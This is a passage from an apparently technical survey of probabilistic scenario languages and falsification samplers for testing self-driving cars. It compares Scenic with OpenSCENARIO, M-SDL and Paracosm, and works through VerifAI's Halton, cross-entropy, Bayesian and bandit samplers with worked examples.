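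Reachability pruning uses requirements about the future. If a car has to enter an intersection within 10 seconds and never drives faster than 15 m/s, it cannot cover more than 150 m, so Scenic can discard any starting position further away. If the car must also stay on the road, Scenic can measure the distance along the road, which rules out more positions on winding streets. Removing a bad position this way avoids a whole simulation, whereas the other three methods avoid only a quick draw and check.

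In Fremont and colleagues' experiments, pruning sometimes reduced the number of attempts by a factor of 3 or more. However, Scenic's documentation for version 3 lists only containment and relative heading (the orientation method) as techniques it currently applies. Users of that version may not get the savings from size and reachability, and may have to restrict the starting positions by hand.

### Soft requirements

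`require[0.9] B` is supposed to make condition B hold in at least 90% of scenes. Scenic enforces B as a hard requirement with probability 0.9 and otherwise ignores it. How often B holds depends on when Scenic decides whether to enforce it. Suppose B is true in only 10% of draws.

If Scenic decides once per scene and sticks to the decision through all the rejected attempts, B holds in every scene where Scenic enforces it, and in a tenth of the others by luck:

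0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91.

Suppose instead that Scenic decides afresh at every attempt. An attempt produces a scene with B with probability 0.1, since such a scene passes either way. It produces a scene without B with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, when B is false and Scenic happens not to enforce it. The remaining 81% of attempts are rejections. Among the accepted scenes, the share with B is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.09) ≈ 0.53,

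far below the promised 0.9. Every rejection gives the sampler another chance to skip the requirement. In general, if B has a prior probability of q, deciding afresh gives q / (q + (1 − p)(1 − q)), which reaches p only when q is at least p/(1 + p). For p = 0.9, B would already have to be true in about 47% of draws.

According to Scenic's *Scene Generation*, the tool first chooses which requirements to enforce and returns to the second step after a rejection, so it makes this choice only once per scene. In this example, B therefore holds with probability 0.91. But the formal definition in the appendix to the 2019 paper makes the random choice inside each run of the program, discards the runs that fail, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. That gives 0.53, even though the same appendix says that B will clearly hold with probability at least p. This claim is true of the documented procedure,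 and the formal definition needs correcting.

Deciding once per scene whether to enforce B preserves the guarantee but takes more attempts. The average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 attempts per scene, compared with 1/0.19, or about 5.3, for deciding again at each attempt. The limit of 2,000 attempts can also weaken the guarantee when B is very rare. If B is true in one draw in a thousand, about 13.5% of the calls that enforce it end in an error. If the user calls `generate` again after an error, the new call makes a new decision, and the share of scenes with B falls to about 0.89.

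Hard requirements, soft requirements and randomness also appear together in control improvisation, an abstract problem that Fremont and colleagues connect with Scenic. They therefore call the generation of concrete scenarios "scenario improvisation". Control improvisation is the problem of constructing a generator whose outputs always meet a hard constraint, meet a soft one with at least a given probability, and are sufficiently random. In the basic form of the problem, outputs are random enough if no single one is too likely. A Scenic program is more demanding, because its random draws specify how likely every scene should be.

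### Alternatives to starting over

Rejection sampling discards every scene that breaks a constraint, whether one car is 10 cm off the road or everything is wrong. It doesn't use the failed scenes to choose the next one. In *Concretization of Abstract Traffic Scene Specifications Using Metaheuristic Search*, Babikian, Semeráth and Varró (2023) try to use the near misses. They turn each constraint into a number that is zero when the constraint holds and otherwise measures how far the scene is from satisfying it, such as the distance a car would have to move to be on a road. A genetic algorithm keeps the better scenes, combines and alters them, and repeats until all the numbers are zero.

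They compared this method with Scenic on three maps: a small town from the CARLA simulator, a Hungarian test track and a set of streets in Budapest. They made each test case by generating a random scene and recording every relation between its vehicles (who is ahead of whom, who is close, who can see whom). The task was then to generate a new scene with the same relations. They conclude that Scenic's sampling does not scale well enough to assure the safety of self-driving cars as road-vehicle standards require.

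These test cases are much stricter than most Scenic programs. They constrain every vehicle relative to every other, and the number of ordered pairs rises from 2 for two vehicles to 6 for three and 12 for four. Scenic could not express some of the relations, such as certain cycles, so Babikian and colleagues left them out and checked them only after Scenic had produced a scene. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with Fremont and colleagues' finding that a few hundred attempts are enough for reasonable scenarios. I think the search is better for someone who needs any scene that satisfies a long list of conditions. It doesn't sample from a specified distribution, though, so the share of its scenes in which a car fails is a poor estimate of how often the car would fail under the program's distribution.

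Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods common in probabilistic programming, could in principle do both. It starts from one valid scene, proposes a small change, such as moving a car by half a metre, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the scenes follow the right distribution in the long run. Because it stays near scenes that already work, it may waste fewer attempts. But it can take a long time to move between groups of valid scenes, such as those on different streets, if everything in between is invalid. Fremont and colleagues leave the question of whether such methods would be effective for Scenic to future work.

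Fremont and colleagues note that moving agents make this harder because Scenic treats the simulator's physics as a black box. Some sampling techniques analyse the code to work out which earlier draws could satisfy a later requirement, but they cannot do this through a black-box simulator. Others use derivatives, which most simulators don't provide. The simplest kind of Markov chain needs neither, but it has to run a full simulation to evaluate each proposed change, and it needs many samples to cover the scenario because neighbouring samples are so similar.

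Rejection sampling also uses simulation time, because it discards runs that violate a requirement. If one run in 20 meets the requirement and each run takes 30 seconds, getting an accepted run takes ten minutes on average. By default, Scenic 2 tried up to 100 simulations from the same starting scene before giving up on it, while Scenic 3 tries one and then needs a new scene. According to Scenic's version history, the default changed because further simulations from the same scene might well fail in the same way.

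The change also affects the distribution of accepted runs. Suppose two starting scenes are equally likely, and every run from the first meets the requirement, but only 10% of runs from the second do, because the agents act at random. If Scenic draws a new scene after every failure, runs from the second scene make up 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, of the accepted runs, as the program's definition requires. If Scenic tries each scene up to 100 times, the second scene almost always produces an accepted run, so its share rises to about half.

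## OpenSCENARIO, M-SDL and Paracosm compared with Scenic

In a cut-in, a car overtakes the ego in the next lane and then moves in front of it, leaving the ego much less room to brake. In Scenic, a programmer could place the other car at a random distance behind the ego and give it a behaviour that follows the lane until it is 5 to 15 m ahead and then changes lanes. The program defines how likely each distance is, and Scenic samples one. Other scenario languages divide the work between author and tool differently.

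### Fixed numbers in OpenSCENARIO XML

OpenSCENARIO is the car industry's standard for describing driving scenarios. ASAM, which sets standards for the industry's development and testing tools, maintains two forms of it. The older form, originally called OpenSCENARIO 1.x, is an XML format that simulators can read easily. ASAM (2026) describes the contents as a storyboard of actions, such as lane changes, and the conditions that trigger them.

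In *Cut-in*, an example from ASAM's standard, the ego drives at 100 km/h in the right lane of a straight highway, 84 m behind a car going at the same speed. A second car starts 100 m behind the ego in the left lane, at 110 km/h. Once it is 20 m ahead of the ego, it changes lanes along a prescribed trajectory. The second car takes about 43 seconds to gain the required 120 m if the ego keeps its speed, and less if the ego slows down. The file leaves open only how the ego drives and how the simulator computes the physics.

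An author who wants variation can turn the 20 m into a parameter and add a second file that describes how it varies. ASAM's *Parameter value distribution file* lists normal, uniform and Poisson distributions and histograms among the options. Each applies to a single parameter, independently of the other parameters. If a file varies both cars' speeds over overlapping ranges, the second car will sometimes be slower than the ego and never cut in.

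### Ranges in M-SDL and OpenSCENARIO DSL

Foretellix, a company that makes testing software for automated vehicles, published its Measurable Scenario Description Language, or M-SDL, under an open licence in September 2019. Foretellix's *Measurable Scenario Description Language Reference* (2020) contains a cut-in program. Shortened, and with comments added, it looks like this:

```
scenario dut.cut_in:
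    car1: car
    do serial():
        # phase 1: overtake the ego
        get_ahead: parallel(duration: [1..5]s):
            dut.car.drive()
            car1.drive() with:
                position([5..15]m, ahead_of: dut.car, at: end)
        # phase 2: move across in front of it
        change_lane: parallel(duration: [2..5]s):
            dut.car.drive()
            car1.drive() with:
                lane(same_as: dut.car, at: end)
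```

`dut.car` is the ego. The program states what must be true at the end of each of two phases, and the tool works out how `car1` gets there. In the full version, the ego drives at 30 to 70 km/h in the first phase, and `car1` starts 5 to 100 m behind it. The road needs at least two lanes, and the cut-in can come from either side.

By default, the tool picks random values from these ranges for each run, but it has to choose the distance, duration and speeds together so that they are compatible. A car that starts 100 m behind the ego must gain at least 105 m in at most 5 seconds, so it has to average at least 21 m/s (about 76 km/h) faster than the ego. If the phase lasted one second, the difference would have to be at least 105 m/s. A tester can narrow the choice with a constraint such as `keep(it.get_ahead.duration == 3s)`, without editing the original program.

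M-SDL was the starting point for OpenSCENARIO 2.0. According to Foretellix (2020), ASAM's concept paper for that version used M-SDL for all its language examples. In the paper, ASAM planned for version 2.0 to include every feature of 1.0 and to provide a way to convert old scenarios. ASAM released version 2.0.0 on 20 July 2022 (ASAM, 2022). It then maintained versions 1.x and 2.x in parallel and split them into two standards to avoid confusion. According to ASAM's *Backward compatibility*, these are called OpenSCENARIO XML (1.x) and OpenSCENARIO DSL (2.x, for "domain-specific language"), and XML releases are incompatible with the DSL.

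The current version of the DSL is 2.2.0, dated 19 March 2026. ASAM (2026) lists the DSL and the related standards as in maintenance mode but still collects change requests. ASAM recommends the XML form for precise, predictable scenarios and the DSL for large-scale testing.

A DSL program can be even less specific than the M-SDL one. In an example from ASAM's *Scenario abstraction*, an emergency vehicle cuts in from the right on any road with at least two lanes. The program doesn't specify a map or any speeds, and it calls a `cut_in` scenario that someone has to define separately. The tool finds a suitable road and may choose a police car, an ambulance or a fire truck.

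Formally, a DSL program defines which runs are valid. ASAM leaves the choice among them to the simulation tool's developers. The tool may produce a single valid run, a representative subset, or the runs that reach a coverage goal most efficiently.

### Streams in Paracosm

Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues (2019), in *Paracosm*, treat every part of the simulated world as a reactive object, which receives streams of values and produces new ones as time advances in fixed steps. A car's position is a stream, and so is the picture from its camera. In their main example, a pedestrian starts to cross the road when the ego comes within a certain distance. A cut-in in the same style might look roughly like this:

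```
gap = VarInterval(5, 15)
trigger = pos.Zip(egoPos).Map( _ - _ ).Filter( _ > gap )
tick.SkipUntil(trigger).TakeUntil(inEgoLane).foreach( /* steer */ )
```

The second line pairs the two cars' positions at each step, subtracts one from the other, and lets a value through only when the lead is greater than `gap`. The third makes the car steer from that moment until it is in the ego's lane. A Paracosm author has to program the manoeuvre, whereas an M-SDL author only describes its result. Paracosm can also build the road, with the number of lanes as another parameter.

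`VarInterval` specifies a range but not how likely each value is. Paracosm chooses values to cover the range well. For parameters with a few possible values, Majumdar and colleagues define coverage to mean that, for any k parameters, every combination of their values appears in at least one test. Twenty parameters with two values each have more than a million combinations, but by their formula 43 random tests are enough to include every combination for any two parameters with 99% probability. For continuous parameters, they measure coverage by dispersion, the volume of the largest empty box between the tests. They keep it low with a Halton sequence, a fixed series of points that fills a space more evenly than random draws.

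The Paracosm paper compares random sampling with the Halton sequence on a neural network that had to avoid a pedestrian, using 100 runs for each. The largest box containing no samples took up 9.2% of the parameter space with random sampling and 4.1% with the Halton sequence. The car hit the pedestrian in 7 of the random runs and 10 of the Halton runs, too small a difference to show that better coverage finds more failures.

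In another experiment, a network trained on data without fog had to follow a car through fog. The test required the ego vehicle to move at least 5 m in 15 seconds, because a vehicle that never moves passes any test that only forbids collisions. It failed to do so in 15 of 49 runs with dense fog and in 1 of 51 with lighter fog.

### Constraints or probabilities

| Language | Other car's lead when it starts to change lanes | How often each value comes up |
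|---|---|---|
| OpenSCENARIO XML | 20 m | always 20 m, unless a second file varies it |
| M-SDL | 5 to 15 m | random by default, subject to the other constraints |
| OpenSCENARIO DSL | any range the author gives | the tool decides |
| Paracosm | any range the author gives | the tool spreads the values evenly |
| Scenic | any distribution the author gives | the program decides |

The main disagreement is over whether a scenario should include only constraints or also probabilities, which require its author to decide how often each situation comes up. Scenic includes both.

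Supporters of constraints first point to coverage. In ASAM's tutorial, a car ahead of the ego swerves out of the lane and exposes a stopped vehicle. The scenario's author sets a goal of at least ten swerves to each side with `cover(side, event: end, target: 10)`. If too few swerves go right, adding `keep(side == right)` makes the tool produce more. A tool that selects sides to meet the goal can do so in 20 runs, while 20 random choices between equally likely sides would meet it only 18% of the time. If the program matched real traffic and only 5% of swerves went right, getting ten of them would take 200 runs on average. ASAM also argues that working out specific starting values takes engineering time and makes it harder to discover unexpected variations.

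Companies and regulators also want to exchange scenarios. Foretellix's *M-SDL the autonomous vehicles verification language is now open* (2019) includes among its aims sharing scenarios, running them on several testing platforms and using them in regulation. Constraints suit these purposes because a tool can check them against a recorded drive, whereas a single recording cannot show whether a probability distribution is right. M-SDL's cut-in program, for example, can both generate cut-ins in a simulator and recognise them in data from a test track. Official tests often specify ranges too. A draft in ASAM's *Scenario examples*, based on a United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping, specifies a duration of at least five minutes and speeds from 0 to 60 km/h.

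Leaving out probabilities also spares engineers from having to invent them. An engineer who writes `Range(5, 15)` in Scenic makes a 5 m gap as likely as a 15 m gap, perhaps without any data on how drivers cut in. This is a good reason for caution, but ASAM does intend to support probabilities. ASAM planned in its concept paper to include distributions, with a uniform one as the default. Its *Parameter distributions* still describes built-in distribution functions as planned, and shows how to call external code for them in the meantime. A scenario that depends on such code is harder to exchange, because the recipient needs the code as well. Eclipse openPASS, an open-source traffic simulator, adds its own file format because OpenSCENARIO cannot describe a random mix of vehicles.

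The case for distributions is strongest when testers want to know how often a system fails. Suppose a car that cuts in starts either 10 or 80 m behind the ego and has to be 10 m ahead after either 2 or 5 seconds, so it has to gain 20 or 90 m. If it can drive at most 20 m/s faster than the ego, it can gain up to 40 m in 2 seconds or 100 m in 5 seconds. Three of the four combinations are therefore possible, since the car can't gain 90 m in 2 seconds.

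A tool that picks the duration first uses the 2-second cut-in in half of the runs. A tool that picks the starting distance first uses it in a quarter, and one that chooses evenly among the three possible combinations uses it in a third. If the ego crashes in every 2-second cut-in and in no others, the three tools report crash rates of 50%, 25% and 33% for the same scenario, although all three comply with the OpenSCENARIO DSL standard. A Scenic program that draws both values evenly and rejects the impossible combination always uses the 2-second cut-in in a third of the runs, apart from sampling error.

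That makes the result reproducible, but the crash rate on real roads is a third only if the program's probabilities match real traffic. Constraints and coverage goals are enough for finding failures, and they avoid using most runs on ordinary situations. Estimating a failure rate requires someone to supply the probabilities, and it is better to have them in the program, where others can question them, than hidden in a tool's settings.

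### Scenic with Autoware

Ito and Azumi (2026), in *VAST*, connected Scenic to Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, and to AWSIM, a simulator built to work with it. They chose Scenic as the most suitable mature language that supports probabilistic scenario generation. They valued its combination of hard and soft requirements and found it easier to read and learn than either form of OpenSCENARIO, though they did not test this with users. They described OpenSCENARIO 1.x as specialised for deterministic scenarios, which overlooks its distribution files.

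Scenic's driving library reads OpenDRIVE maps, while Autoware and AWSIM use Lanelet2 maps, so Ito and Azumi wrote a module that builds Scenic regions, such as roads, intersections and crosswalks, from the lane boundaries in a Lanelet2 map. Autoware's existing test framework, Scenario Simulator v2, accepted only OpenSCENARIO 1.2, so they added an interpreter for Scenic. They also made the simulator wait for Scenic's instructions before each time step. Scenic sets the ego vehicle's start and goal, and Autoware does all the driving.

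The first experiment used an intersection where buildings hide the crossing traffic. In the baseline, Scenic placed another vehicle anywhere on the approach lane and released it after a random delay. In the constrained version, the vehicle started near the intersection and set off when the ego approached. A run counted as an edge case if the two vehicles passed through the same point less than 2 seconds apart, or came within 3 seconds of colliding at their current speeds and directions. The baseline produced 10 edge cases in 25 runs and the constrained version produced 20. The average time to find one fell from 260 to 110 seconds.

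This result provides little evidence about the value of probabilities, since both versions drew random values. The gain came from better placement and timing, and perhaps from higher speeds, since the other vehicles averaged 11.5 m/s in the constrained runs and 7.5 m/s in the baseline. A constraint language could describe the same placement and timing.

The second experiment, which made more use of a fixed distribution, had a vehicle run a red light at an intersection with poor visibility. Ito and Azumi compared Autoware with and without information from a Dynamic Map, a service that combines data from roadside sensors and sends it to cars. They ran 50 simulations in each condition with matched random seeds, so both conditions had the same mix of situations. Collisions fell from 39 without the map to 20 with it. In several of those 20, the ego slowed down for a distant vehicle that the map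 had reported, and a nearer vehicle that did not yield then hit the ego. The simulated map received exact positions without delays or lost messages, so a real one would probably help less.

Sampling a scene took less than 0.1 seconds, even with 16 other vehicles, while each simulation took between 100 and 160 seconds. Faster sampling would barely have reduced the total time.

### Rovers on a salvage mission

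Robots that work together raise a further problem, because the set of machines under test can change during a run. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2026) developed the language SCSL for such systems in *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications*. In their example, n rovers cross dangerous terrain to collect m items, with more rovers than items because some may get stuck or break down. The test passes if at least m rovers reach the site by one deadline and at least k return with items by a later one. With six rovers, four items and k = 3, the test can still pass if two rovers fail on the way out and one more fails on the way back.

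An SCSL scenario describes the required behaviour with temporal logic, step-by-step instructions or both. The tool chooses each test step during the run because nobody can predict which rovers will still be working. It can also remove a broken rover from the test or add a new one.

The author can also list variables that the tool may change to make the temporal logic formulas true. If the list is empty throughout the run, the tool only observes, and a false formula counts as a failure of the rovers. Scenic, by contrast, discards a run that violates a `require` condition.

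## VerifAI and the search for failures

A single run in a realistic driving simulator can take a minute or more, so testers want to simulate cases where failures are likely. They can analyse the neural network and the rest of the vehicle separately, and run them together only on suspicious cases. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) tried this on a car with an automatic emergency brake. VerifAI, which followed two years later, simulates the whole system in every test and can use the results to choose the next test.

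### The network and the vehicle apart

The analysis of the vehicle uses the always-right and always-wrong classifiers described earlier. If U⁺ is the set of starting conditions from which the car stays safe with the always-right classifier, and U⁻ the set for the always-wrong one, the region of uncertainty is

U⁺ \ U⁻,

the conditions that are in U⁺ but not in U⁻. Computing it requires no images. In the experiment, a starting condition was just a speed of up to 40 mph and a distance of up to 60 m from a stationary vehicle. The car had radar with a range of 30 m and relied on its camera only beyond that, so the region contained only distances above 30 m.

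The network can be analysed without any driving. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia generated 1,000 images of a road with one car, varying its distance, its sideways position and the brightness, and gave them to AlexNet, an image classifier. They interpolated between the results to predict AlexNet's output for any other combination. The predictions were right for about 91% of 300 further images. The analysis showed that AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, between the two lanes, perhaps because its training data contained few such pictures.

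Combining the two analyses gave a short list of candidates for full simulation. In one, with a dark image and the obstacle in the middle of the road, the car started 40 m away at 25 mph and crashed, with a robustness of −24.60. Robustness here is the smallest distance to the obstacle in metres, so the simulated car evidently drove on through it. Two of the other candidates also led to crashes, but in three the car stayed safe with margins of 7 to 10 m. The always-wrong classifier is a worst case, since a real network may begin to classify correctly as the car gets closer.

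As a control, the researchers took a crash that began at 27 mph and 45 m and moved the obstacle sideways to a position where AlexNet recognised it, keeping the speed, distance and brightness the same. Robustness rose from −23.86 to 9.09, which is good evidence that the misclassification had caused the crash. A second classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car less than 5 m away, but this made no difference because the radar covers that range.

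The method needs a rule for which picture belongs to which distance, to link the two analyses. In this experiment, the user defined that rule by hand. VerifAI relies on a simulator that provides the link automatically by rendering the camera's view.

### One pass through VerifAI

Dreossi and colleagues built VerifAI from four modules: a feature space, a set of samplers, a monitor and an error table. The simulator is a separate program that exchanges data with VerifAI over a network connection.

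A test by Fremont and colleagues in the CARLA simulator shows how the parts fit together. The ego turns right at an intersection. Its light turns green as it approaches, but a car on the crossing road runs the red light. The specification requires the two cars to stay more than 5 m apart. One pass goes as follows:

1. A Scenic program defines the feature space. It leaves open the intersection, the crossing car's speed (5 to 12 m/s) and how far apart the two cars are when the light changes (10 to 30 m).
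2. The sampler picks a value for each feature, say 9 m/s, 20 m and one of the map's four-way intersections.
3. VerifAI passes these values to the simulator, which runs the test while Scenic controls the crossing car.
4. The monitor computes ρ from the finished run. If the cars came within 3.8 m of each other, ρ = 3.8 − 5 = −1.2.
5. Because ρ is negative, VerifAI adds a row to the error table with the feature values and ρ.
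6. The sampler picks the next values. An active sampler uses the −1.2 to do so, and a passive one ignores it.

The loop ends after a fixed number of runs or at a time limit. The user sets a threshold, and a run that scores below it counts as a failure. The example in VerifAI's *Basic Usage* sets the threshold to 0.5, which suits a monitor that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the monitor returned ρ in metres, runs that satisfied the rule by less than half a metre would also count as failures.

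That example also turns off the recording of safe runs, which saves space but makes the failures harder to interpret. If 60% of failures happen at night, that suggests darkness is dangerous only if a smaller share of the safe runs also happened at night. Other examples in VerifAI's *Tutorial / Case Studies* print a second table with the safe runs.

Fremont and colleagues ran the right-turn test 2,000 times on each of two CARLA maps. About 21% of the runs on one map and 17% on the other violated the specification. The distance at which the light changed had the largest effect, and most failures happened when it was between 15 and 25 m. Average robustness also differed a lot between intersections. The worst had four-lane roads and a turning radius of about 6.5 m. In further tests there, the two cars often merged into the same lane at the same time.

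The ego in this test used a planner and a controller that follow lanes, obey traffic lights and avoid collisions. It had no learned perception, so its failures cannot come from a network misreading an image. Every run includes a car that ignores a red light, so the percentages are not accident rates for real traffic.

Plain random sampling was enough here because about one run in five failed. If only one run in 10,000 failed, there would be about an 82% chance (0.9999^2000) that 2,000 random runs would find no failures. An active sampler can do better if earlier results help predict where the failures are.

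### Handing variables to an outside sampler

A Scenic program fixes the probability of every situation in advance, which conflicts with active sampling. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020), a study of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, extended Scenic with external parameters, whose values come from an outside sampler. For example, a program could draw the colours of two cars from a realistic distribution while an optimiser chooses the distance between them.

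In the right-turn program, one would write `VerifaiRange(5, 12)` instead of `Range(5, 12)` for the crossing car's speed. Scenic then takes the speed from VerifAI's Halton sampler by default. The line

`param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'`

switches to the cross-entropy sampler. An engineer with a hunch about where failures lie can give this sampler a starting distribution, such as `VerifaiParameter.withPrior(Normal(10, 3))`, which makes values near 10 more likely at first.

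For each scene, the outside sampler supplies its values first, and Scenic then samples the rest of the program with those values fixed. After the simulation, VerifAI returns the score to the sampler. A scene that breaks a `require` condition never reaches the simulator and so has no score, but the programmer can set a value for the sampler to receive instead. A high value steers the search away from settings that rarely produce a valid scene.

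Features that Scenic still chooses at random add noise to the search. If VerifAI's sampler sets the speed but Scenic picks the intersection, the same speed may lead to a crash in one run and a safe turn in the next, and the sampler cannot account for the difference. Active sampling also changes what the failure rate measures. Once the sampler has moved towards the failures, 90% of its runs may end in a crash even if only 1% would under the original program.

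### Uniform and Halton samplers

The uniform sampler is simple. It draws every value independently, and its results are easy to analyse statistically. Sampling directly from a Scenic program keeps this independence but follows the distribution the program defines. Dreossi and colleagues used this method to study a March 2017 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which a human driver turned left into the path of an autonomous car. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. The researchers varied the starting positions and added a simulated intersection that warned the autonomous car, to find out how early the warning had to come.

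Independent draws leave gaps and clusters. The Halton sampler avoids them with the same fixed sequence that Paracosm uses. To get the i-th value, one writes i in binary, reverses the digits and puts them after the point:

- 1 is 1 in binary, which gives 0.1, or 1/2
- 2 is 10, which gives 0.01, or 1/4
- 3 is 11, which gives 0.11, or 3/4
- 4 is 100, which gives 0.001, or 1/8

The next values are 5/8, 3/8, 7/8 and 1/16. For a speed between 5 and 12 m/s, the first four tests would use 8.5, 6.75, 10.25 and about 5.9 m/s. After eight values, each eighth of the range contains exactly one, whereas eight uniform random draws leave between two and three eighths empty on average. A tester can therefore stop at any time and still have covered the range fairly evenly.

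A second feature uses base 3 (1/3, 2/3, 1/9 and so on), and each further feature uses the next prime number. The method works less well with many features. The ninth and tenth use bases 23 and 29, so their first 22 values are 1/23, 2/23, 3/23, … and 1/29, 2/29, 3/29, …. Because both rise together, none of those 22 tests combines a low value of one with a high value of the other.

Halton sampling works best when there are only a few features and the tester has no prior idea where the failures are. In the aircraft study, Fremont and colleagues used it to spread a small number of tests evenly over the day.

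### Learning from earlier runs

The cross-entropy sampler divides the range of each feature into equal buckets and gives each bucket a probability. It picks a bucket according to these probabilities and then a random value inside it. As results come in, it moves probability towards the buckets that produced failures. If f_j is the share of failures in bucket j and q_j is the bucket's probability, the cross-entropy is

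−Σ f_j ln q_j,

which is lowest when q_j = f_j for every bucket. The sampler thus moves towards the distribution of the failures themselves.

Suppose a feature has four buckets at 25% each, and each failure multiplies every bucket's probability by 0.9 and then adds 10 percentage points to the bucket where the failure occurred. After one failure, that bucket has 0.9 × 25% + 10% = 32.5%. After ten failures in the same bucket, it has about 74%, and the other three have about 9% each.

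This is useful for producing many examples of a known kind of failure. In the aircraft study, all starting positions along 2,000 m of runway were equally likely at first. After about 1,200 runs, the sampler had put 79% of the probability on a 200 m stretch where the aircraft often failed. The same tendency is a drawback when the tester wants to find different kinds of failure, because early failures in one bucket leave few runs for the others.

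Bayesian optimization builds a statistical model of ρ, often a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every point in the feature space. A common rule is to test next the point where ρ could plausibly be lowest. Suppose the model predicts ρ = 2.5 ± 0.5 for a crossing speed of 8 m/s and 1 ± 2 for 12 m/s. The lower ends of these ranges are 2 and −1, so the next run uses 12 m/s, and its result updates the model.

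Bayesian optimisation uses information from near misses, since a fall in ρ from 4 to 1 is informative even though neither run failed. It suits computationally demanding simulations with a few continuous features. It is less suitable for very long searches, because the computation for a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs. Sudden jumps in ρ can also make the model's predictions inaccurate. *D4+* (2025) used VerifAI's Bayesian and cross-entropy samplers in CARLA to search for adversarial driving manoeuvres.

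VerifAI also offers simulated annealing, which moves from point to point and sometimes accepts a worse one to escape a local optimum. The 2019 paper classifies it as passive, while VerifAI's *Search Techniques* lists it as active. The standard algorithm is active, because it uses each new point's score to decide whether to move there.

### The multi-armed bandit

Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, added a multi-armed bandit sampler, which balances exploring new regions against returning to those where it has already found failures. The name comes from a gambler who wants to play the slot machine with the best payout rate but has to try the others to find out which one it is. In the sampler, each bucket is a machine and each failure is a payout.

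After every bucket has had one try, the sampler gives each a score:

Q = μ + √((2/T) ln t)

Here t is the number of runs so far, T is the number of runs in this bucket, and μ is the share of those runs that failed. The square root is a bonus for buckets with few tries. At t = 100, two buckets of the same feature might look like this:

| Failures | Tries (T) | μ | Bonus | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
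| 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.52 | 1.77 |

The sampler tries the second bucket next, despite its lower failure rate, because four runs are too few to judge it. If the next six runs there all end safely, its score falls to 1.07, and the first bucket is slightly ahead again.

In one sentence of the paper, the algorithm picks the bucket that "minimizes" Q. This must be a slip, because in the step-by-step description it picks the bucket with the maximum Q. Minimising Q would favour buckets with few failures and many tries, the opposite of what a falsifier should do.

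The score counts only failures, not near misses. Until the first failure, μ is zero everywhere, and the sampler spreads its runs evenly over the buckets. The sampler also scores each feature separately. Suppose a car fails only when it is either slow and near or fast and far. If all four combinations of speed and distance get equal numbers of runs, "slow", "fast", "near" and "far" all have the same failure rate, so the pattern doesn't show up in the scores. For future work, Viswanadha and colleagues suggest analysing how features vary together. They designed the bandit mainly for specifications with several ranked objectives, but it also works with one.

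### Five simulators at once

Viswanadha and colleagues also made VerifAI run several simulations in parallel, and tested this on seven scenarios in CARLA. The scenarios were based on a list of typical pre-crash situations from the US road safety agency, NHTSA. Each configuration ran for 30 minutes, with at most about 30 seconds of simulated time per run. The specification required the centre of the ego to stay at least 5 m from the centres of other vehicles. The speedup is the number of runs with five simulators divided by the number with one:

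| Scenario | Speedup | Width of confidence interval, relative to one simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns left across the ego's path | 3.96 | 0.51 |
| Ego turns left across an oncoming car's path | 4.27 | 0.48 |
| Ego overtakes a car and returns to its lane | 3.87 | 0.48 |
| Another car overtakes the ego and returns to its lane | 4.27 | 0.53 |
| Ego overtakes, but the other car speeds up and blocks its return | 2.73 | 0.61 |
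| Pedestrian crosses in front of the ego | 3.26 | 0.56 |
| Pedestrian crosses, and the ego and another car must both stop | 5.04 | 0.44 |

The speedups vary partly because some scenarios end a run early when a condition is met, so runs differ in length. This may also explain why five simulators completed slightly more than five times as many runs in the last scenario.

The last column concerns the 95% confidence interval for the probability of failure. The interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so a speedup of 4.27 should reduce it to 1/√4.27, or 48% of its former width. An interval half as wide makes the estimated failure rate about twice as precise. Viswanadha and colleagues describe this less accurately as double the coverage of the search space. The gain in precision is also approximate, because they calculated the intervals from Halton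 samples, which are not independent draws.

Parallel runs can leave an active sampler with less information when it chooses a point. With five simulators running, it may have to choose a new point before it has the results of the other four. This doesn't affect the Halton sampler, because its sequence never depends on results. In the current version, a user turns on parallel runs by replacing `generic_falsifier` with `generic_parallel_falsifier` and setting the number of workers, according to VerifAI's *Running Falsification in Parallel*.

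In the same experiments, cross-entropy sampling found the most counterexamples, the bandit sampler slightly fewer, and Halton sampling fewer still. Plots of the sampled points showed cross-entropy concentrating on small areas, while the bandit covered more of the space. Viswanadha and colleagues conclude that the bandit offers the best balance between the number and diversity of failures. They judged diversity from the plots, without a numerical measure, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the number of failures.

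The specification also makes some of the counterexamples doubtful. Viswanadha and colleagues say that violations roughly correspond to collisions or near-collisions. But if lanes are 3.5 m wide, the centres of two cars are about 3.5 m apart when one overtakes the other in the next lane. This breaks the 5 m rule even if both cars drive perfectly. In the three overtaking scenarios, a sampler could therefore collect many "failures" that are ordinary passes, and a higher count would not necessarily mean the sampler was better at finding dangerous driving.

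### A language model as the sampler

A newer kind of sampler uses the meaning of the features. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a language model proposes each new test. Its prompt contains the names of the inputs and outputs, the earlier tests and their robustness, the recorded outputs, and the moment that determined ρ.

In one benchmark, a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. A test consists of ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake at different times. Full throttle without braking reaches 120.2, so ρ is about −0.2. With full throttle at only the first three of the seven points, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, and the car just passes. A numerical optimiser has to find the small failing region of this ten-dimensional space by trial and error, whereas a language model can start from the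 knowledge that throttle raises speed and brakes reduce it.

The comparison used 21 specifications from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification tools. On 14 of them, the language model needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools, which included Bayesian optimization and other search methods. On six, it typically found a failure in the first simulation. But the benchmarks are public, so the model's training data may have included some of them.

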